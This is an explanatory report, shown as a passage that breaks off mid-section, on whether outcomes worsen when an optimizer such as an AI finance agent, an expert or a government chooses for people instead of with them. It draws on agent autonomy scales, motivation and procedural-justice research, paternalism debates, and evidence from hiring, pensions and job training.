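# Whether outcomes degrade when an optimizer chooses on people's behalf

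## What it means to choose for people or with them

People live with many decisions that others make for them, such as a doctor's choice of treatment or a city's choice of where to put a park. Whoever decides may know more than the people affected and find a better option than they would have. Those people may still be no better off, because they may carry out half-heartedly a plan they had no part in, and the plan may serve aims they do not share. An optimizer is any person, institution or AI system that selects the option scoring best on some measure of people's interests. The question is whether outcomes get worse when an optimizer chooses for people, even where its option scores higher than the one they would have picked. This question arises in courts, clinics and town halls as well as in software design.

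A household budget is a small example of the problem. In May 2026 OpenAI released a feature that lets its chatbot, ChatGPT, read a user's bank accounts. In the example in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a user with a salary of $110,000 writes one sentence asking for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. With no further input from the user, ChatGPT goes through fourteen weeks of spending and returns a finished budget: at most $450 a month on dining and $300 on shopping, a 24-hour wait before any purchase over $75, and an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. It estimates that the plan could save about $705 a month in total. However, ChatGPT cannot change the accounts, so the household has to set up the transfer and keep to the caps itself.

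The system could instead draft the budget with the household. It could show a couple where their money went, ask what they would least like to give up, and set out several ways to save the same amount. Suppose they keep their Friday dinners out, cancel a gym membership neither of them uses, and settle on a transfer of $400. A financial planner comparing the two budgets might well prefer ChatGPT's. It is harder to say which budget would leave the couple with more money in September and fewer regrets.

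### From imposed to self-chosen

The two budgets differ in who decided what was in them. A decision is imposed when someone else makes it without the consent of the people who live with it, and self-chosen when those people make it themselves, alone or by agreement or vote. Several arrangements fall between the two.

| Point on the range | Who settles the content | The household's budget |
|---|---|---|
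| Imposed decision | The optimizer, without consent | The bank caps restaurant spending on the couple's card and tells them afterwards |
| Voice | The optimizer, after hearing people's views | The couple explain what matters to them, and the planner then fixes the caps |
| Veto | The optimizer proposes, and people can refuse | The planner writes the budget, and nothing takes effect until the couple approve it |
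| Shared decision | Both together | The planner and the couple trade drafts until they agree on one |
| Self-chosen decision | The people who live with it | The couple write the budget, perhaps with a planner doing the sums |

The largest step in the table is from voice to veto. Voice is the chance to state one's views before someone else decides, so an optimizer can listen carefully and still do what it would have done anyway. A veto is a form of decision control, which is the power to settle or block the outcome. Even with a veto in place, the optimizer keeps a good deal of influence because it picks the proposal that people can refuse.

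Some everyday arrangements are hard to classify as choosing for people or with them. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The person can formally veto it, but if they never read the notice, it works much like an imposed decision. Delegation means knowingly handing a decision to someone or something else, so the person consents to the result without deciding any of its content. Deference means adopting an adviser's option while formally keeping the decision. The couple would be deferring if they accepted ChatGPT's budget as written, since they had full control but every figure came from ChatGPT.

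Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, similarly distinguish asking an AI system for information from acting on its recommendation with little checking, comparison or thought. They call the second behavior "AI delegation", and it includes much of what this report counts as deference. They write that it is unclear how common this behavior is, because most studies record people's intentions or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI for important decisions.

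### Where current AI agents stand

Engineers have graded automation for decades, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as browsing, buying or editing files. The scale is based on the user's role, with five roles in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper compares them by keeping the model, its tools and the user's request the same and changing only the role. An operator plans the work, while the agent suggests a search query or summarizes a report on demand. A collaborator receives a draft plan, edits it directly and can take over any task. A consultant can comment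 and ask for changes, and the agent then rewrites the plan. An approver gives approval in specified risky situations, and an observer only monitors.

These roles do not line up neatly with the range from imposed to self-chosen, because Feng and colleagues rank them by how much the user participates, not by how much control the user has. A consultant may exchange dozens of messages with an agent and be unable to take over the work, while an approver who rarely hears from it can still refuse. What an approver can refuse also depends on how the role is defined. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent needs an approver only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, which would leave the user no veto over anything that goes smoothly.

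The scale also covers only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request. If one partner in a household asks for a budget and an agent enforces it, the budget is imposed on the other partner, however closely the first partner worked with the agent.

Consumer products now range from advising people to acting for them. ChatGPT's finance feature only advises, as does Anthropic's Claude Personal Finance, which can read accounts but cannot move or invest money, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Meta's agent Muse gives people a partial veto. It makes plans, fills in forms and negotiates bills, but checks with the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Lower-risk tasks that the person has already authorized go ahead without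 a new request. Meta's executives justified this in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) by saying that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Rowan, an agent from the budgeting company Rocket Money, goes further. It texts customers when it spots a way to save and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026).

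*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, all of which can work at the collaborator level or above. The index included only agents that met this condition, so it can't be used to estimate how many products stay below that level. The highest level at which an agent can work also doesn't show how much people steer it in practice. The best figures on steering come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

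A single product can also move along the range from veto to delegation as people get used to it, even if its design doesn't change. New users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Whether it matters that a machine takes over a decision depends on the decision. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe autonomy as the competence to make informed judgments, combined with values that are authentically one's own. They consider losing some ability to write code or do mental arithmetic fairly minor if the person reaches their larger goals more easily. They are much more troubled by people losing control over their decisions and values. By that standard, a couple who let ChatGPT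 add up their restaurant bills give up very little, but they give up rather more if they let it decide that they should spend less on restaurants.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose where an agent sits on such a scale. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before each action. Improving the models therefore does not determine how far AI systems should choose for people, and anyone deciding that needs to know how the different arrangements affect results.

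### Five ways to measure a result

Much of the apparent disagreement among researchers who compare ways of deciding comes from measuring different things. One measure is the quality of the option, meaning how much good it would do if people carried it out completely. OpenAI tested for something close to this when it worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. The feature's default model at launch scored 79 out of 100 on a mix of response quality and accuracy, but individual plans can still be flawed when the average is good. In OpenAI's own example, the user spent about $1,620 on dining in fourteen weeks, or roughly $500 a month. ChatGPT estimated that a $450 cap would save $150 to $250 a month, when it would save around $50 unless the spending varied widely between months.

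Fit is how well the chosen option matches the needs and values of the people concerned. A sound budget can still fit badly, as the dining cap would for a couple who see their friends only in restaurants. Follow-through is how fully, and for how long, people carry out a decision. OpenAI's benchmark does not measure it, and the closest the announcement comes is one tester's remark about "a realistic monthly plan I could actually follow". Durability is how long a decision stays in force before someone changes or drops it. It differs from follow-through because a budget can stay in force for a year while nobody keeps to it. Satisfaction is how people feel about the decision and how it was made.

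A change in who decides can push these measures in opposite directions. When the couple insist on their Friday dinners, fit improves but the projected saving falls. If a planner listens to them but then gives them the budget already on file, they may well feel better about a plan that hasn't improved. Follow-through will be excellent on a budget that allows any spending, but that budget won't help them.

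Durability is the easiest of the five to misread because a decision that lasts can seem successful. ChatGPT's plan covered June to August. A household still following its caps the next spring, after a pay cut or a new baby, might be committed to the plan or might have stopped reviewing it. Couples also keep bad arrangements because one of them dreads reopening the argument. Durability counts in a decision's favor only if the decision still suits the people living under it and they could change it if they wished.

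### A simple model

A short formula keeps the main quantities apart:

value = (benefit if fully carried out × share carried out) − cost of deciding

The burden of deciding is the time, effort and quarreling it takes to reach a decision. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the optimizer's budget would be worth 100 if the household followed all of it, but the household follows only half. The household has no burden of deciding in this case. Its own budget would be worth only 80 if fully followed, but it follows 70 percent of it, after an evening of discussion that adds a burden of 3.

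Optimizer's plan: 100 × 0.5 − 0 = 50

Self-chosen plan: 80 × 0.7 − 3 = 53

The household's plan is worse, but it produces a slightly better outcome. At the same 50 percent follow-through, the optimizer's plan would have to be worth 106 to match the household's result of 53. The household must carry out a little over 66 percent of its own plan to stay ahead, which requires most of its 20-point lead in follow-through.

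If a machine carries out either plan in full, the optimizer's plan yields 100 and the self-chosen plan yields 80 − 3 = 77. Even if a machine reliably handles only one eighth of each plan and the household carries out the rest at its usual rate, the optimizer's plan is slightly ahead, by 56.25 to 56. It moves ahead this early because the gap in this invented example was small to begin with, but in general, a lead in human follow-through matters less as a machine does more of the work.

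A machine can carry out some parts of a plan more fully than others. Rowan can cancel a subscription. An automatic transfer needs one decision and then runs by itself, although the couple can always move the money back. If the plan includes eating at home, the couple have to do that themselves.

The formula is accurate only if half the effort brings half the benefit and both benefits are in the same units. But a household that pays off half an overdraft may still owe the whole monthly fee. And if the optimizer's 100 counts only dollars saved, while the couple also care about their Friday dinners, a plan that fits them poorly was never worth 100 to them, so the comparison is wrong even if they follow the plan completely.

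### Why choosers and non-choosers are hard to compare

The obvious way to fill in the formula is to compare people who chose with people who did not. Suppose households that wrote their own budgets carried out 70 percent of them, and households that took the machine's budget carried out 50 percent. The 20-point difference may not be due to choosing.

Part of the gap may come from diligence, since households that write a budget may be the sort that keep to any budget. Part may come from suitability, if households picked caps they could live with and would have kept to the same caps if a planner had set them. Both contribute to the selection effect, a difference in results that arises because different people choose different options, not from the act of choosing. The rest of the gap is the process effect, the change in results caused by how the decision is made when the option and the people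 stay the same.

If the gap comes entirely from diligence, persuading other households to write their own budgets will achieve nothing. If it comes from suitability, the gain is real, but an optimizer that knew the household well enough could produce it too. Only the process effect is a gain that an optimizer can't match by choosing better. If diligence accounts for 15 of the 20 points and the act of choosing for 5, an ordinary household that switches to writing its own plan goes from 50 percent follow-through to 55. Its plan then yields 80 × 0.55 − 3 = 41, which is less than the optimizer's 50.

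Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. In Anthropic's programming data, novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise in 28 to 33 percent. Experts may pick different tasks, so Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from people in the same broad occupation group. It describes this as only a partial answer. Random assignment does better, as in laboratory voting experiments where a computer randomly overrides some votes, so that some groups choose a rule and others have the same rule imposed on them.

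### Three positions

There are three positions on whether and why outcomes degrade. Two differ on how large the numbers in the formula are, and the third differs from them on whether the formula is complete.

The argument for deciding with people is that they have information about their own lives that an optimizer lacks, and that they follow through more fully on decisions they helped make. On this view, an option that the optimizer scores lower can leave them better off.

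The case for letting the optimizer choose is that people often misjudge their own interests. On this view, a good optimizer can also predict how well a choice will fit people and whether they will follow through, and allow for both, or a machine can make both irrelevant by doing the work itself.

Some argue that choosing has value in itself because people lose something when others choose for them, even if every measured outcome is the same or better.

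## The case for deciding with people

Writers who hold that choosing for people usually makes results worse seldom deny that experts know a great deal. Besides pointing to local knowledge and follow-through, they argue that people accept a decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and that people who never decide never get better at it, an argument that goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. A hard test for all four arguments is an optimizer that knows every relevant fact about people's circumstances and preferences and can work out which option suits them best. If such an optimizer could choose for people without doing harm, then ignorance was the only problem, and better data would fix it.

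### What people know about their own lives

The classic argument from knowledge comes from the economist Hayek (1945), whose *The Use of Knowledge in Society* disputes whether a single authority could plan a whole economy. He granted that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was a small part of what a planner needs. The rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine stands idle half the day, or that a surplus in the warehouse would cover a break in supplies. Another of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty.

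Hayek gave two reasons why these people can't simply report what they know to a central authority. Circumstances change from day to day, so plans have to change quickly too. And a central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, even though those details may determine the right decision. He concluded that a person's local knowledge is of use only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him or are made with his active coöperation". This allows for shared decisions as well as ones the person makes alone.

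Hayek thought that to decide well, the person on the spot also needs to know how the decision affects everyone else. In a market, prices carry that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without having to know why. A couple drawing up a budget or a patient weighing an operation has no such signal for much of what they need to know, so an adviser can contribute a lot.

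The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource and write their own rules for it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the inshore fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who had fought over the best spots. They listed every fishing location and spaced the locations so that no net would block the fish from the next one. Then they drew lots for starting places and moved along one place a day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. Ostrom thought officials could have written such rules only by posting staff to fish there for a long time. The rules also needed little outside policing, since fishers would defend the good spots when their turn came. Communities that write successful rules may differ in other ways from those that don't, so her cases are better evidence that users can write good rules than that an outsider's rules would have failed.

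If the knowledge argument is right, an optimizer's choices will fit people worst where their circumstances vary most and change fastest, and will fit better as the optimizer gets better information. A planner working from records alone would refute the argument if its choices fit people in those settings as well as their own choices do.

This argument doesn't apply to a perfectly informed optimizer, as Hayek conceded in his opening lines. Given all the information, the preferences and the available means, he wrote, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic". He thought no single mind could ever be in that position. Part of his reasoning is now dated, because his planner saw averages, whereas ChatGPT's finance feature reads a household's individual transactions. Those records still don't show that the Friday dinners are the only time the couple see their friends, or that one of them expects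 to lose a job. The couple could mention these things, or a good enough system might guess them, and each correct guess would weaken the case for leaving the decision to the couple.

### Why people carry a plan out

Even if the optimizer has guessed everything correctly and its budget fits the couple perfectly, they still have to follow it, which means cooking at home on a wet Tuesday. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, concerns people's reasons for doing things like this. In *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, Deci and Ryan (2008) hold that the kind of motivation generally matters more than the amount.

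Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, trace the different kinds of motivation to three psychological needs. Competence is feeling able to do something, relatedness is feeling connected to other people, and autonomy is feeling that one acts willingly. In the theory, autonomy is both a need and the defining feature of the best kinds of motivation, as Bradshaw and Ryan note in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*. The table lists the kinds of motivation from least to most autonomous.

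| Kind of motivation | What moves the person | The couple's Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing; there is no intention to act | They order in, since they doubt that cooking would save much |
| External regulation | Reward or punishment | They cook because the bank blocks their card in restaurants |
| Introjection | Guilt, shame or pride | They cook because going over the cap would make them feel like failures |
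| Identification | A goal they value | They cook because they want to clear the overdraft |
| Integration | A goal that they have squared with their other values | They cook because living within their means is part of the life they want |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment | They like cooking |

Deci and Ryan class external regulation and introjection as controlled motivation, and the three kinds below them in the table as autonomous motivation. People need not move through these kinds in order. A threat or a reward is enough to produce external regulation in anyone who feels able to comply. If people also feel attached to a group that approves of the behavior, they may introject it. To make a reason their own, they have to understand its purpose and fit it in with their other goals, and Ryan and Deci argue that heavy pressure prevents this.

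An imposed plan should therefore fade once nobody checks on people or pays them to follow it, while a plan whose reasons they endorse should last. Rewards can also spoil activities that people already enjoy, but Ryan and Deci limit that claim to activities that are interesting in themselves. Few people would start a budget for fun, so the main risk with a budget is that the couple never adopt its purpose as their own.

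If people who endorsed a goal gave up as soon as people under pressure did, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Ryan and Deci cite studies in which people who endorsed their reasons for acting were more likely to take medication reliably and keep weight off. But patients may come to endorse a treatment because it is working, so the link doesn't settle which causes which. Trials that isolate how the way a decision is made affects follow-through are a narrower test, and they bear directly on imposed decisions.

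Perfect information would not solve this problem for an optimizer, because knowing that the couple would be happier without an overdraft doesn't make them want to cook. In a laboratory experiment that Deci and Ryan describe, however, people took on the purpose of a dull task more fully when the experimenters gave a reason for it, acknowledged how people felt about it and offered choice with little pressure. An optimizer could do all of that with a plan it had written itself, which gives it another way to solve the problem. The theory allows that people may come to endorse a rule someone else made, and children presumably acquire many of their values this way.

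### Autonomy and independence

Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy, which means acting willingly, from independence, which means not relying on others. Readers of this theory often take autonomy to mean doing things alone, and Deci and Ryan name other psychologists who have read them that way. Each can occur without the other. Someone who gladly relies on a friend is dependent but autonomous, while someone who refuses all help in order to look mature is independent but acting under pressure. Ryan and Deci also cite a study of Korean and American samples in which autonomy was more strongly associated with collectivist attitudes than with individualist ones.

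People can therefore defer or delegate and still be autonomous in this sense, so long as they hand over the decision willingly and agree with the reasons for the result. A couple who read ChatGPT's budget, find it sensible and adopt it in full can be acting autonomously, even though a machine produced every figure. They would not be acting autonomously if they wrote their own budget because they were ashamed to ask for help.

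In Ryan and Deci's theory, an activity can be autonomous without being enjoyable. Their own example is a student who does homework because it will help in a chosen career. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, describe the theory as if only enjoyable activities could be autonomous, which is a similar mistake. But they also point out that people may keep a sense of control after handing a decision to a benevolent proxy, provided they do so freely, and this fits the original theory well.

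Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) use "autonomy" in another sense. In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, an adviser gives "decisional autonomy" by setting out the facts and declining to recommend anything. In six experiments with 3,867 participants, they found that people facing hard choices thought such advisers less competent and less helpful than advisers who made a recommendation. A patient who hears "I would choose Treatment A" can still choose B, so this result doesn't show that people would rather not decide. Kassirer and colleagues also say that they were not testing coercion. The motivational argument is an objection to pressure, so it is not a reason to withhold advice.

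### Being heard and being respected

When a decision binds people who want different things, they may not all be able to endorse the result. Researchers on procedural justice study what makes the losers accept it. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s. They distinguished decision control from process control, which is power over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears.

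Thibaut and Walker's early findings give only limited support to the case for deciding with people. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, had students in North Carolina and Hamburg compare twelve ways of settling a dispute, from a decision-maker with total control to plain bargaining between the parties. Based on earlier experiments, they expected people to favor procedures in which the parties controlled the evidence and a third party controlled the decision. In other words, people in conflict wanted to present their own case and then have someone else decide, perhaps because the realistic alternative was deadlock. In an earlier experiment, however, people with weak evidence had preferred to give the third party little power.

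Thibaut and Walker later tied the choice of procedure to the kind of dispute. They thought that the decision-maker should control the evidence when the parties disagree about what is true, and that the parties should control it when their interests conflict, according to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*. How much a $450 dining cap would save is a factual question, and an optimizer can fairly take charge of it. The partners' interests conflict over who gives up what. Most real disputes mix the two kinds, and Sevier's experiments suggest that people see the difference as one of degree.

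Being heard can matter even to people who lose. The obvious explanation is that people expect to win more often if they can argue their case. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another, the relational model, in which people look to a procedure for signs of their standing in a group. In *Procedural Context and Culture*, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list three signs: the authority treats people with the respect due to full members, it seems to care about their needs, and it decides on the facts and without bias. They expected the second sign to matter most when an outsider enters a dispute, because the outsider gains power. Even a mediator, whose suggestion the parties are free to reject, can put strong social pressure on the side the suggestion doesn't favor.

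On this account, people will accept and obey a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure treated them properly. Lind and colleagues said it would count against the account if people with more voice still rated a procedure as fairer after controlling for the three signs, because voice must then be working in some other way. In their two questionnaire studies, the three signs appeared to explain the link between voice and perceived fairness. There is also evidence for the rival explanation. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) acknowledge studies in which people's reactions varied with how favorable they found the outcome and how much control they felt they had over it.

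A perfectly informed optimizer would learn nothing from consulting people. A designer who saw consultation only as a way to collect data would therefore remove it once the predictions were good enough. If the relational model is right, people would then take being left out as a sign that they don't count, and would resist a plan they might otherwise have accepted.

It is less clear that an AI system could give people the respect they want. Platow, Brewer and Eggins observe in *Authorities' knowledge of shared group membership* that relational models assume the authority belongs to the person's own group. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) likewise suggest in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* that people who don't identify with the group an authority represents may care mainly about what they get. A resident may well feel slighted when the city council's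 software ignores local views on a park, but a couple using a budgeting app may care only that it saves them money. If so, the legitimacy argument hardly applies to the app.

Under the relational model, voice works through what people believe about the procedure, so an optimizer could consult people, ignore their answers and receive the same goodwill until someone found out. The model gives good reason to hear people but much less reason to give them a veto.

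### Getting better by deciding

The last of the four mechanisms requires real decisions, so it would not work with sham participation. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that perception, judgment and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that a person who follows custom makes no choice. He compared these powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. He also thought it absurd to live as if earlier generations had learned nothing, and wanted the young to be taught the results of human experience. An adult's task is to work out which of those results apply to his or her own circumstances and character, and Mill thought that people don't become good at this when others do it for them.

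If the argument is right, the decisions people make for themselves will start out worse than an optimizer's and catch up. In an invented example, an optimizer's budget is worth 50 to a household every year, while the household's own budget is worth 45 in the first year and improves by 3 a year. The household's budget is better from the third year on, but its total is still slightly behind after four years (198 to 200) and moves ahead in the fifth (255 to 250). The optimizer would look better in an evaluation that stopped after twelve months.

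The argument depends on that yearly improvement, which requires repeated decisions and results that people can learn from. A monthly budget provides both, but a patient who chooses once between two operations, and never finds out how the other would have gone, gets little practice. If people who made their own decisions for years became no better at deciding than people who had watched a good optimizer and read its reasons, Mill would be wrong about this mechanism, though he also valued individuality on other grounds.

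An optimizer with perfect information can choose well every time, but the couple get no practice at choosing. They may never need that skill if the optimizer is always there, just as few people now need to do long division. The skill matters most where people are supposed to keep a veto, because someone who has not thought about money in ten years is poorly placed to notice that a budget has gone wrong.

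### What better prediction changes

The formula for the value of a plan helps show how much of this case would still hold if the optimizer were ideal. In the earlier invented example, the couple's own budget yielded 53, after subtracting 3 for an evening's argument. Suppose an ill-informed optimizer imposes a budget that it scores at 100 but that is worth only 70 to the couple, because it cuts the Friday dinners. At 50 percent follow-through, they get 35. With perfect information, the optimizer's budget really would be worth 100 to them, and they would get 50. Better knowledge therefore narrows the gap with the couple's own budget from 18 to 3, and the remaining gap comes from how much of each plan the couple carry out.

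The optimizer could also predict the budget the couple would have written and impose it. If they follow it as well as they would have followed their own, they get 80 × 0.7 = 56 and avoid the argument, so imposing it gives the better result. But if they carry out only 60 percent because nobody asked them, they get 48. The break-even point is 66.25 percent, so in this example deciding with the couple gives the better result this year only if imposing the same budget lowers follow-through by more than 3.75 percentage points. Even if the drop is smaller, deciding with them could give the better result in later years because of the practice they gain.

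That drop is a process effect, and an optimizer that could predict everything would predict it too. If the drop were large enough, the optimizer would get the best result by asking the couple to decide.

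## The case for letting the optimizer choose

People who would let an optimizer choose can accept that a plan may work less well when someone else imposes it. But they argue that many decisions need little follow-through, and that people who choose for themselves often choose predictably badly. Choosing also takes time and attention. And a much better option can make up for much weaker follow-through. In the invented household example, a budget worth 120 if fully followed would yield 60 at 50 percent follow-through, compared with 53 for the couple's own budget.

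The main evidence comes from hiring, pensions, job training and the placement of refugees. In each case, it matters whether the result depended on people making an effort after the decision. Once an employer has picked a better pension fund, the saver doesn't have to do anything else, but a student still has to attend a better course.

### Banning bad options or advising against them

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory saving and limit how much people can borrow. Her argument begins with a friend who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't listen. Almost anyone would grab the friend's arm. The friend wants to stay alive but is mistaken about how to do so. Conly thinks many smokers and people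 in debt are in much the same position, because errors in thinking keep them from reaching their own goals.

The facts would be enough to stop the friend if there were time to explain them. Conly argues that they do less for smokers, who "sort of know" the danger but don't vividly imagine it. Higher prices help, but about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she wrote. That rate has since fallen considerably without a ban, which weakens her example. She also sees no clear line between the paternalism people accept, such as seat-belt laws and prescriptions, and the paternalism they reject. A tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable for a smoker has the same effect as a ban. She concludes that the only test of such a law is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it restrains.

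A rule that made people resentful or careless enough would fail Conly's test, though she thinks critics usually overstate such side effects. She agrees that everyone, lawmakers included, reasons badly at times, and she takes this as a reason to have an elected government make the rules rather than an elite.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, accepts much of the evidence about human error but would generally leave people free to refuse an optimizer's choice. He proposes "choice engines", which use some information about a person to recommend one or more options. Someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours would get a short list. An engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to costs and benefits that come soon. In one of Sunstein's examples, a buyer may pass over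 a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years, because the $800 comes first.

Engines can be more or less forceful. A mild one might recommend a pension plan, while a moderate one would make plans with high fees harder to choose, for instance by showing an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid those plans. Sunstein wants to preserve a lot of freedom because people differ. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. An engine that had enough information about its user could show such warnings only to people who benefit from them.

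In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein also argues that people have limited mental bandwidth, and that making them choose when they would rather not can override their wishes as much as choosing for them. The effort of deciding counts against a plan in the formula for its value, and for a dull or technical decision it may outweigh anything the person gains by choosing.

Conly thinks that steering people while leaving them free to refuse is "the worst of both worlds", since it manipulates them and still lets them smoke. Her disagreement with Sunstein depends on how many people would opt out by mistake. Suppose a savings rule would benefit 80 people in every 100 by 10 each and harm the other 20 by 15 each. If nobody can opt out, the total benefit is 80 × 10 − 20 × 15 = 500. If people can opt out and exactly the right 20 do so, the total rises to 800. But each of the 80 who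 opts out by mistake forgoes 10, so the total drops below 500 if more than 30 of them do. Conly expects many such mistakes, while Sunstein expects a good engine to prevent most of them.

Sunstein warns that a choice engine may be biased, or may serve a company that wants to sell plans with high fees. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises the opposite worry, that the greatest danger comes from a choice engine that works well. People who always get good advice have little reason to refuse it, and Mill would have expected their judgment to weaken.

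### Managers who overruled a test

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules usually predict how people will fare at least as well as trained professionals do. Researchers have since compared rules with experts in many fields, including the decision whether to hold an arrested person in jail before trial. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied managers who saw a rule's prediction and could overrule it.

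The managers worked for 15 firms that hired people for jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. Half of these workers left within about 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. People hired after a location introduced the test stayed substantially longer than people hired before.

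Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. The people hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even when the applicants they chose from were similar. This suggests that managers weren't making exceptions only when they had noticed something the test missed, since those who made the most should then have hired better people. The managers don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more skilled workers. Where the researchers could measure workers' output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it.

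The study was observational, and its data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose applicants rated green had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran further comparisons to limit this problem but could not remove it.

The finding is good evidence that a formula can choose better than an expert, but weaker evidence that it can choose better than people choosing for themselves. The managers were choosing other people, and an interviewer learns much less about an applicant in an hour than a couple learn about their own habits over years. The result did depend on effort, since the workers had to keep turning up, but they had all applied for the job, so they weren't carrying out a decision that someone had imposed on them.

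### Pensions that fill themselves

Automatic enrollment comes closer to choosing for people. An employer pays part of each worker's wages into a retirement account (usually a 401(k) in the United States) unless the worker opts out. Early research, including a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea, found that this greatly raised the share of employees who contributed (reported in Choi, Laibson and colleagues, *Smaller than We Thought?*, 2024). In Denmark, Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that when employers paid more into pensions, most workers didn't cut their other saving, so their total saving rose. Tax subsidies, which work only if people respond to them, added very little.

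Automatic saving ought to be the optimizer's best case, since the payroll system makes the contributions without the employee having to act. To measure how much of the gain in saving lasts, Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same balance, after allowing for job changes and withdrawals.

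Projecting the effect from employees' first year, as earlier research had done, made the policies appear to raise saving by 2.6 percent of income. The fullest estimate was 0.6 percent, which is $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone who earns $50,000.

Part of the difference arose because workers who had to enroll themselves caught up. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about 25 percent of workers hired before automatic enrollment participated after one month, and about 80 percent did by the twentieth month. Other workers left their jobs before earning the right to keep their employers' contributions. Departing employees withdrew 42 percent of their balances in cash. Many employees also declined the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent accepted the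 third.

The default required nothing of savers except that they leave the money alone. Much of the gain disappeared when people had a reason to act, especially when they changed jobs. Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people save and withdraw in the same way at every later employer. But withdrawal rates are also high in other large datasets, so the gain has probably been much smaller than early studies implied.

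These results support Conly's position over Sunstein's if the withdrawals were mistakes. Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from old jobs harder to withdraw, which would remove some of the freedom that makes automatic enrollment easy to accept. But the withdrawals may have been sensible, since someone who has just lost a job may need the money for rent more than for retirement.

### Training accounts and reluctant counselors

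Job training requires far more from people after the decision. The US Department of Labor funded an experiment on how firmly counselors should guide jobseekers in spending public money on courses. The program randomly assigned 7,920 people, most of whom had lost their jobs, to one of three arrangements in eight local areas (Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano, 2011, *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts*).

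| Arrangement | Counselor's role on paper | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Structured Choice | Steer people to courses likely to pay off, and reject poor choices | $4,625 |
| Guided Choice | Hold required sessions, then approve any feasible course on the state's list | $2,861 |
| Maximum Choice | Help only on request | $2,888 |

The results appear to favor firm guidance. Six to eight years later, people in Structured Choice earned about $500 more per quarter than people in either of the other groups, according to Mathematica's *Larger Training Awards and Counseling Improve Cost Effectiveness, Long-Term Outcomes*. They were also more likely than people in Guided Choice to finish their training (62 percent versus 58 percent) and to work in their chosen field (32 percent versus 27 percent).

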